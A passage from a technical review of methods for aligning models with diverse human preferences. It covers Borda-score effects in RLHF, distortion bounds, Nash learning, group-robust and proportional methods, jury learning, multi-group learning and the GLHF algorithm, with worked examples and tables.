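| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates against the other two responses are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so B gets the highest reward even though most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4.

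### Compromises and candidates

40% of annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. Borda scores generally favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them. A developer may want this, but Borda scores can also favour a response that hardly anyone likes much.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. One type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The last values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones only 1. But if each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time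 and has the highest Borda score. In each comparison, the two types who slightly prefer the medium summary outweigh the one who strongly prefers the alternative, because the logistic function $\sigma$ flattens when the difference in value is large.

The result also depends on how often each candidate appears in the comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the developer draws A and B equally often. B has the higher Borda score only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Adding three paraphrases of A or B to the pool would lower C's share from a third to a sixth and put A ahead without changing anyone's opinion.

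Paraphrases matter in practice because developers usually sample the candidate responses from a language model, which often gives the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. This limits the effect of adding another near-duplicate, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

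Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how much the choice of candidate answers matters. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking of answers for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the questions whose ranking could change, moving less than a quarter of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change it. These calculations from survey answers show that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it affects trained language models.

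Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. In the example, this routine data preparation step changes the winner from B to A, because A then always beats B and C in the data. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority.

Real reward models can't score each response independently, because all the scores come from one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that this restriction can violate even the weakest requirement of a voting rule. When reward models are linear in fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

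### How much average utility a method can lose

These comparisons record which response people prefer, but not directly by how much. Suppose both groups in the example value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If the larger group values B at 0.5, the average value is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A. If it values B at only 0.2, B's average falls to 0.52 and A becomes the better choice. Annotators who always pick the response they value more would make the same choices in both cases.

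In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility a method can lose for this reason. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations of users. With a distortion of 2, users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

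They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(x) - u_i(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. People choose more consistently when the difference matters more to them, so win rates give some information about how strong their preferences are.

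That information is incomplete. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. With $\beta = 4.6$, suppose 18.7% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 81.3% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group picks $a$ 99% of the time, while the second picks it 39% of the time because its members value the alternatives only slightly more. Overall, every response wins half of its comparisons, so a developer who sees only these results can't identify $a$, although its average utility is 0.187 and that of the others is 0.081. The ratio is 2.3,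 and it approaches 2.34 as the second group's utilities shrink.

If each user supplies several comparisons, a method could in principle use the pattern in each person's answers to find $a$. But the lower bound still applies to RLHF and to any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower bound. It compares responses rather than scoring them individually, treating training as a game between two policies in which the winner is the one whose response annotators prefer. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. If one response beats every other by majority, and nothing keeps the policy near a reference policy, the policy always gives that response. If majority preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper,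 scissors, the policy chooses randomly among the responses.

The proof that Nash learning achieves the bound is short. The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half of its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues then relate win rates to utilities. A user's chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ exceeds one half by at most

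$$\beta\big(L\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\big), \qquad L = \frac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2}{\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Averaging over users and over the two policies' responses gives

$$0 \le L\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi^*),$$

where $U$ is average utility. The ratio $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_N)$ is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(\beta)$. The argument still works when both policies have to stay near a reference policy, and it doesn't depend on how the developer chose which pairs to compare.

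The results for RLHF are worse. Without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, RLHF always outputs the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most $D(\beta)^2$, which is 5.5 when $\beta = 4.6$. For large $\beta$, it is at least about $\beta$, twice the best achievable value.

With a limit on that distance, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and there are three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A minority of 0.02% of users values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority. If $c$ appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, then $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$, even though $a$ beats $b$ in 73% of direct comparisons. Suppose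 also that the reference policy almost never produces $c$, and the limit prevents training from changing that. RLHF then favours $b$ over $a$, although $a$ has 500 times the average utility.

This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Developers often sample candidates from a model close to the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. They prove that, for any given $\beta$, the distortion has no upper limit if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently. Their bounds on RLHF may not be final, since *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which studies distortion for separate groups, cites a follow-up co-written by Haghtalab with the subtitle "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner".

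Nash learning takes more computation because training has to solve a game instead of a single maximization problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarization experiment in which a model trained this way beat the same model trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. A higher win rate doesn't mean every group is better off. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning always gives A, which 40% of annotators rank last. Its guarantee covers only the average, and in a particular case even the average can be lower than another method's.

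### Average reward across types of user

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy that has to serve several types of user should maximize the average of the types' rewards, because other ways of combining the rewards may not give a definite answer. Comparisons determine a type's rewards only up to a constant, since adding 5 to every reward of one type changes none of its choices.

Suppose response X has a reward of 3 for the first type and 0 for the second, and Y has a reward of 1 for both. A max-min rule, which compares responses by their lower reward, picks Y. After adding 5 to the second type's rewards, X has rewards of 3 and 5 and Y has rewards of 1 and 6, so the rule picks X. The average favours X both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards (plus a constant) always ranks responses the same way after such additions.

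The theorem covers rules that score a response using only the rewards for that response. A developer can instead measure how far a response falls short of each type's best response, as excess risk does. The shortfalls are 0 and 1 for X and 2 and 0 for Y, whatever constants the developer adds, so minimizing the largest shortfall always selects X. This makes the max-min idea workable, but the result depends on which responses are available, as it does with Borda scores. The developer also still needs a way to compare one group's rewards with another's.

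Even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, as the population with the hidden response $a$ shows. Shirali and colleagues study what developers can do if they know more about the annotators. If each annotator labels at least two pairs, the developer can estimate how much people differ and use the estimate to correct DPO approximately. If one user of every type labels every pair, the developer can use an exact method that keeps only the pairs on which all types agree.

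The exact method works because of a property of the Bradley–Terry model. Let $d_u$ be the amount by which type $u$ values $y_2$ above $y_1$. Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$,

$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose } y_2)}{P(\text{all types choose } y_1)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}.$$

The unanimous answers therefore give the sum of the differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. With two types and differences of 3 and −1, both choose $y_2$ 25.6% of the time and both choose $y_1$ 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or $e^2$, so the differences sum to 2 and average 1. In anonymous comparisons, $y_2$ would win 61% of the time, and ordinary DPO would infer a difference of only 0.45.

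However, the method discards 71% of the pairs in this example, and unanimity becomes rarer with more types. If every type is indifferent, four types agree by chance on one pair in eight, and ten types on one pair in 512.

Shirali and colleagues consider losses that train the policy directly and depend on the prompt and responses only through their probabilities under the new and reference policies. Such a loss is consistent if minimizing it leads to the best policy as the data grow. They prove that if there are more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind discards all pairs with any disagreement, so no better one exists. Unanimous answers can be used because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the sum of the types' differences. The probability of a mixed answer also depends on how that sum is divided among the types, and a policy trained on the average doesn't contain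 that information.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length responses. The policy's ranking of responses agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they kept sampling the simulated users' answers for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the discarded data. With real annotators, it seems more practical to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the average to relabel the comparisons, as they also suggest. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several reward models.

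### Alternatives to averaging

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group principle to rewards. With $r_k$ as group $k$'s reward, their policy maximizes

$$\min_k \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

An algorithm called expectation–maximization alternates between assigning annotators to groups and fitting a reward model for each group, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what a group loses when the developer fits a single reward to everyone. The bound is higher for groups that supply a smaller share of the feedback and for groups whose preferences are more distinctive.

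If the reward models are accurate and the optimization is exact, no other policy achieves a higher value of this objective. The guarantee means little if the groups' rewards aren't on a common scale, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) also notes that training can be unstable when the objectives compete, and that training several reward models before reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

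Group-robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), pursues a similar aim without reward models. The worst-group objective for such a method is to minimize $\max_k L_k(\pi)$, where $L_k$ is a preference loss like DPO's on group $k$'s comparisons. The developer has to know each annotator's group, and raw loss has the same weakness here as raw risk. If one group splits 50 to 50 on every pair, the highest logarithmic loss can't fall below 0.69, so once the policy predicts another group's preferences as well as a coin flip would, predicting them better doesn't lower the objective.

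Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead try to give each response a probability in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. They point out that if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty always produce it, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. Their method, population-proportional alignment, doesn't need group labels. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. Let $u_i$ be that lowest win rate for response $y_i$. The policy is

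$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

Each response's probability is then at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ times the share of people who rank it first. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest win rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 1, so the policy matches the population exactly. The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. Suppose half the users rank 20 responses in one order and half rank them in the reverse order. Every comparison is a tie, so the method gives each response a probability of 5%. Each group's favourite therefore gets a tenth of its proportional share, which is 50%. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise win rates can guarantee more than this in every case. Their method also ignores everything below people's first choices.

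The table compares the methods on the example with A, B and C. In this comparison, each group values its first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, and there is no KL penalty.

| Method | Policy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Always B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Nash learning | Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Max-min reward | A 1/3, B 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
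| Population-proportional | A 60%, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

RLHF has the highest average here because Borda scores match average utility when the choices are evenly spaced in value. Users may not want proportional representation from a shared model. If each user gets a random response from the proportional policy, 52% get their first choice ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with 60% if the policy always gives A. The proportional policy makes more sense if the aim is to have a model's responses as a whole reflect the range of opinion.

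Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much proportionality lowers a policy's win rate against a random choice of film. Their policy won 60% of comparisons, while RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77%. But their policy gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while RLHF and Nash learning each gave at least one film 0%. The method has a setting that raises the win rate by making the policy less proportional.

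The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4.1-generated preferences about writing style, the lowest fraction of a proportional share rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50, while the win rate against the original model fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. On preferences about level of expertise, the fraction rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The researchers suspect that errors in classifying the responses obscured the effect.

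### Who loses when training averages preferences

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a single reward on film reviews. Most of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews, and a minority favoured short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but ignored the preference for brevity. The majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so one shared policy could have suited both by writing short, positive reviews.

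Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured each group's loss in a simulation. They programmed 60 raters, 20 per group, to prefer concise, detailed or technical responses, and generated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Each rater followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. The researchers trained one reward model for everyone and, for comparison, a separate model for each of three clusters that an algorithm found in the data. They tested the models on raters who were not in the training set.

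| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the results as a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups were the same size, so the experiment can't show this. The single model did no better than guessing overall, which makes it a weak baseline. With only about 80 test comparisons per group, each group's accuracy has a standard error of five or six points, so the change in the gap could easily be chance.

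The improvement in overall accuracy is much larger than that error. It shows that one simple reward model could not predict three conflicting sets of preferences. But the separate models also had an advantage, because the test matched each rater's preferences with a suitable model. The researchers didn't train a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a shared policy would have treated the groups.

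For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The participants rated 1,761 responses in total and disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

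The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's feedback had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on feedback from liberals than for those trained on feedback from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with feedback from White participants than with feedback from Black participants. These differences were modest but statistically significant across the seven models.

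How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows how much each approach lowered toxicity compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Training labels | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

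The reduction also depended on the rating scale: it was 0.242 with a five-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point one. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping all of them, so the results are evidence against majority voting but not against averaging. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement would leave only about 15% of the responses.

Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score toxicity and emotional awareness, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour depends on whose feedback it learns from and how the developer combines that feedback. It doesn't measure how much any group loses when training averages everyone's preferences, because the researchers didn't ask the groups which of the trained models they preferred.

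## Letting the output depend on the group

A policy that gives every user the same mix of responses cannot do well when half the users want one response and half want another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type prefers a different response, which is worth 1 to that type, and the other response is worth 0 to it. If the policy gives the first type's preferred response with probability $q$, the two types get $q$ and $1-q$ on average, so the average over all users is 0.5 whatever $q$ is. A group-conditioned policy can give each type the response it prefers, for an average of 1.

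The same applies to the comment filter. If it hides jokes from group 1 and shows them to group 2, both groups have an excess risk of zero. The earlier lower bound on the groups' combined error no longer holds, because it was derived for a model whose output can't depend on the user's group.

### What a group-conditioned model needs

The system has to know which group a user belongs to. In the example with two types, a system that identifies the type correctly 80% of the time averages 0.8, and one that guesses at random is back at 0.5. Assistants tied to an account can infer the group from a person's settings, custom instructions and stored memories, but these clues can mislead, and some people would rather not reveal their group.

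Treating the groups differently also has to be acceptable. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable cases. A synagogue may legally require its rabbi to be Jewish, so a model that advises treating Catholic and Jewish applicants alike is wrong. But Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants because it marked down résumés that mentioned women's tennis. The researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether language models distinguish between groups where they should. Two models with nearly perfect scores on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these questions, and telling a model not to be biased made its answers worse. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a blanket instruction to ignore group membership can cause errors.

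Finally, the output should affect only the people who receive it. A website can show a joke to one reader and hide it from another, but if the joke ridicules a real person, that person may object to anyone seeing it. Passengers in one city may like their cars to follow other vehicles closely, but the drivers in front have not agreed to that. In both cases, the output affects people outside the group, so the original conflict returns.

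### Annotator heads and juries

Early group-conditioned models predicted the judgements of annotators, not users. A shared encoder network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, called a head, turns those numbers into a predicted label. If each annotator has a separate head, the model can predict different labels for the same text while learning to represent text only once. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran's model, described earlier, predicted each annotator's label but combined the predictions by majority vote.

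*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted ratings determine the output. The developer describes a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system then draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result. The system models individual annotators because members of a group don't all agree. Its average error in predicting a juror's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

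When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. This changed 14% of the classifications. Jury learning makes the choice of how much weight each group gets explicit, but it doesn't remove the conflict between groups, because a jury still reaches one decision per comment.

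Judgements of a comment can depend on whom it targets as well as on who is judging. A separate head for every pair of annotator group and target group soon becomes impractical. Four groups of each kind need 16 heads, and 20 of each need 400, many of them with very little data. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, use one head per annotator group and one per target group, which takes only 8 heads in the first case and 40 in the second. For annotator group $a$ and target group $t$, the model computes

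$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t, \qquad \text{prediction} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g_a(z) + g_t(z)\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, $e_a$ and $e_t$ are learned lists of numbers that represent the two groups, and $g_a$ and $g_t$ are the heads. The softmax function turns the sum into probabilities. Training on a label changes only the shared parts of the model and the parts for that label's two groups.

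The researchers tested the model on social-media posts labelled by Asian, Black, Latinx and White annotators. They judged each prediction against the labels of annotators from the targeted group, so for a post about Black people they used Black annotators' labels. In the table, F1 is averaged over groups, and the recall gap is the difference between the highest and lowest shares of toxic posts caught across groups.

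| Model | F1, target known | F1, target predicted | Recall gap, target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added heads, every annotator's label | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Added heads, one label per group | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Annotator's group written into the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Heads for target groups only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Knowing who is judging clearly helps, but keeping every annotator's label instead of one per group raised F1 by only 0.01 when the target was known, which is within the variation between runs. The best model caught only 53% of the toxic posts for the Asian group, compared with 70% for the Black group. Gupta and colleagues left out three smaller racial groups because they had too few labels, so adding the heads' outputs hasn't solved the problem of very small groups.

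The developer can change how much each annotator group's prediction counts for each target group without retraining the model. A website could give all the weight to the targeted group, as in this test, or weight every group equally.

### Matching every group's own best predictor

Separate models give no clear answer for a person who belongs to several groups. A patient may be both over 65 and diabetic, and the best model for older patients may disagree with the best model for diabetic ones. Multi-group learning looks for a single predictor $f$ that does nearly as well in every group $g$ as that group's own best predictor in a class $\mathcal{F}$:

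$$R_g(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} R_g(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The groups are sets of inputs and may overlap, and $f$ doesn't have to belong to $\mathcal{F}$.

An example in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is possible even when the groups' best predictors contradict each other. In a medical version of the example, the class contains only two predictors of whether a patient will have a complication, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no. The three kinds of patient in the table are equally common.

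| Patients | Chance of a complication | Best for over-65s | Best for diabetic patients | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 only | 1/2 | Yes | | Yes |
| Both | 2/3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diabetic only | 0 | | No | No |

Among patients over 65, always answering yes is wrong 5/12 of the time and always answering no is wrong 7/12 of the time. Among diabetic patients, always answering no is better, with an error of 1/3. The combined predictor answers yes for everyone over 65 and no for everyone else. Its error is 5/12 for patients over 65, the same as their best predictor's, and 1/6 for diabetic patients, half their best predictor's.

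The two groups' best predictors contradict each other only because the class of predictors is so limited. Always answering no is usually wrong for patients who belong to both groups, but it is never wrong for younger diabetic patients, which makes it the better choice for diabetic patients overall. A predictor that gives each patient the more likely answer has the lowest possible error in every group, so a predictor that meets every group's benchmark always exists. The difficulty is finding one from limited data.

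This argument assumes that each input has a single distribution of correct answers. That is reasonable for whether a patient has a complication, but whether a joke should stay online depends on who is asking. If groups 1 and 2 supply equal numbers of labels, 60% of the labels on jokes favour removal. A filter that removes jokes and keeps arguments then meets the multi-group requirement however the developer groups the comments, even though 70% of group 2's judgements favour keeping the jokes. Adding the reader's group to the input allows a different output for each group, but this doesn't help if the website must make one decision for everyone, such as whether to delete the joke and suspend its author.

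The requirement also limits only the average error in each group, so the prediction for an individual patient can still be wrong, even if that patient belongs to two groups.

### How much data multi-group learning takes

Let $d_G$ and $d_H$ be the VC dimensions of the collection of groups and of the class of predictors. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed is on the order of

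$$\frac{d_G + d_H + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The lower bound holds however much computation the learner uses. The number of groups doesn't appear in the formula and may even be infinite, as long as $d_G$ is finite.

With $d_G = 10$, $d_H = 100$ and $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives about 45,000 examples, ignoring constants. But this $\varepsilon$ is the population-wide measure described at the start. Keeping the excess error to 0.05 within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and about 4.5 million examples.

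Computation is an even bigger obstacle. The algorithm repeatedly calls a training routine that finds the best combination of group and predictor on weighted data. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound on the number of calls is about 2 billion, again ignoring constants.

Both numbers are much lower if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that the developer can list. Suppose each group is defined by values on any subset of ten attributes, such as "women" or "women over 65 in Denver", so that each person belongs to 1,024 groups. Getting excess error down to 0.05 within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population takes about 440,000 examples, or about 22,000 if the class contains a perfect predictor for each group. The training routine also has to find only the best predictor, not the best combination of group and predictor.

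One practical method uses "sleeping experts". *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each expert pairs a predictor with a group. The algorithm goes through the training examples one at a time, and an expert is awake only when the example belongs to its group. The algorithm mixes the awake experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts that do well. For a new input, it uses only the experts whose groups contain that input.

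With 1,000 predictors, 1,000 groups and 1,000 examples from a particular group, the bound on that group's excess error is about $\sqrt{\ln(10^6)/1000} = 0.12$, ignoring constants. Sun and colleagues prove that the same method achieves a bound of about $\ln(10^6)/1000 = 0.014$ in groups whose best predictor is clearly better than the alternatives, and the developer doesn't need to know which groups those are.

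Other work from 2026 studies the case in which every group has a perfect predictor in the class. Ardeshir and colleagues show that the number of examples needed then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, even with infinitely many groups. Their method looks for one function that fits the training data and agrees with some predictor in the class on each group. They also prove that finding such a function is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) proves that with $n$ examples, the best error any learner can guarantee for all groups at once is about $(\log n)/n$. The paper's algorithm reaches $1/n$ if the developer will be judged on one group, chosen before the data are drawn.

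These results assume that the examples are random draws from one population. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner faces $n$ fixed inputs and predicts the label of one of them, chosen at random, from the labels of all the others. Serving $K$ overlapping groups can then multiply some group's error by $(K-1)/2$ compared with serving that group alone. With 10,000 inputs and 141 groups, that is a factor of 70. The factor is 1 if the groups don't overlap. When the examples are random draws, this factor grows at most as a power of $\log n$, however many groups there are.

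### One comparison per user

In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extended this kind of guarantee to preferences between responses. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), works with one prompt and a fixed list of candidate responses, and each user compares only two of them. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. If they didn't, the developer could train on each group separately with Nash learning, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats on average. But ten overlapping groups can create up to 1,024 membership combinations, most of which would have too little data for separate training.

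GLHF keeps a specialist for each group, which consists of a probability for each response and a weight. It repeats five steps:

1. When a user arrives, mix the specialists for that user's groups. Each counts in proportion to its weight times its current step size.
2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user to choose.
3. Score the two responses. If the mixture gave the winner probability $a$ and the loser probability $b$, the winner scores $b/(a+b)$ and the loser scores $-a/(a+b)$. An unexpected winner therefore scores higher.
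4. Calculate each specialist's average score $r_k$ under its own probabilities, and multiply its weight by $1 + \alpha r_k$.
5. Multiply the specialist's probability for each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is that response's score, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a user belongs to two groups whose specialists have equal weights and step sizes and give response X probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The mixture gives X a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative, Y, 0.4. If the user chooses X, X scores 0.4 and Y scores −0.6. The specialists' average scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.55 and 0.45. With $\eta = 0.5$, their probabilities for X rise to 0.87 and 0.52. For the next user in both groups, the mixture gives X a probability of 0.71.

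The full algorithm also shrinks the step sizes as comparisons accumulate and keeps each specialist within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy. After training, it responds to a new user by picking a past round at random and using that round's mixture for the user's groups.

The method works for two reasons. First, the mixture's average score is always zero, so the comparison step leaves the total weight of the specialists unchanged. As with multiplicative weights, this means no specialist can outperform the mixture within its group for long. Second, if one response kept beating a specialist, the fifth step would move the specialist towards that response.

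Let $T$ be the number of users, $m$ the number of responses and $s_k$ group $k$'s share of users. With high probability, for every group at once, the best fixed policy for that group beats GLHF by a margin of at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{T s_k}} + \frac{8(m-1)H}{T s_k}.$$

The margin is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it. $H$ is the KL limit plus terms that grow very slowly with the number of groups and users. For six groups, four responses, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires about 190,000 users from the group. If the group makes up a tenth of all users, the total is 1.9 million comparisons.

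A group's distortion is the best achievable average utility for its members divided by the policy's average utility for them. As data accumulate, each group's distortion is at most the value that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, which is 2.34 if people choose as reliably as in the earlier example. This bound is much lower for groups whose members want similar things. For example, if a group's best single response is worth 0.80 to its members on average and their individual favourites would be worth 0.85, the distortion is at most about 1.09.

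Brodkey and colleagues point out that group-robust preference optimization can leave a group far from its own best result if another group has a higher loss, whereas GLHF compares every group with its own best fixed policy.

They tested GLHF on two sets of ratings, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The first came from 3,369 people who rated four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, plus everyone together. For the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas, and they combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the distortion in the worst-served group.

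| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF does almost as badly as Nash learning when it isn't given the groups, so most of the improvement comes from conditioning on them. In the coffee study, choosing a coffee at random was better for the worst-served group than either method that served everyone the same mix. Both methods raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Choosing at random did much worse in the second study because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

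The formula above doesn't explain these good results, because for the roughly 3,000 training comparisons in the coffee study it gives a margin of about 0.85 for the whole population, which rules out very little. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. The second study shows how one language model portrays sixteen kinds of people, and real people may differ less or in other ways. Neither study trained a language model, and each used a short, fixed list of responses to a single question.

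### Covering several views in one answer

A language model doesn't always have to choose between the responses that different groups want, because one answer can present several views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review work on three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views on an issue that people actually hold.
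- Steerable pluralism means responding faithfully from a particular perspective, or as a particular group or role would, when asked to.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it.

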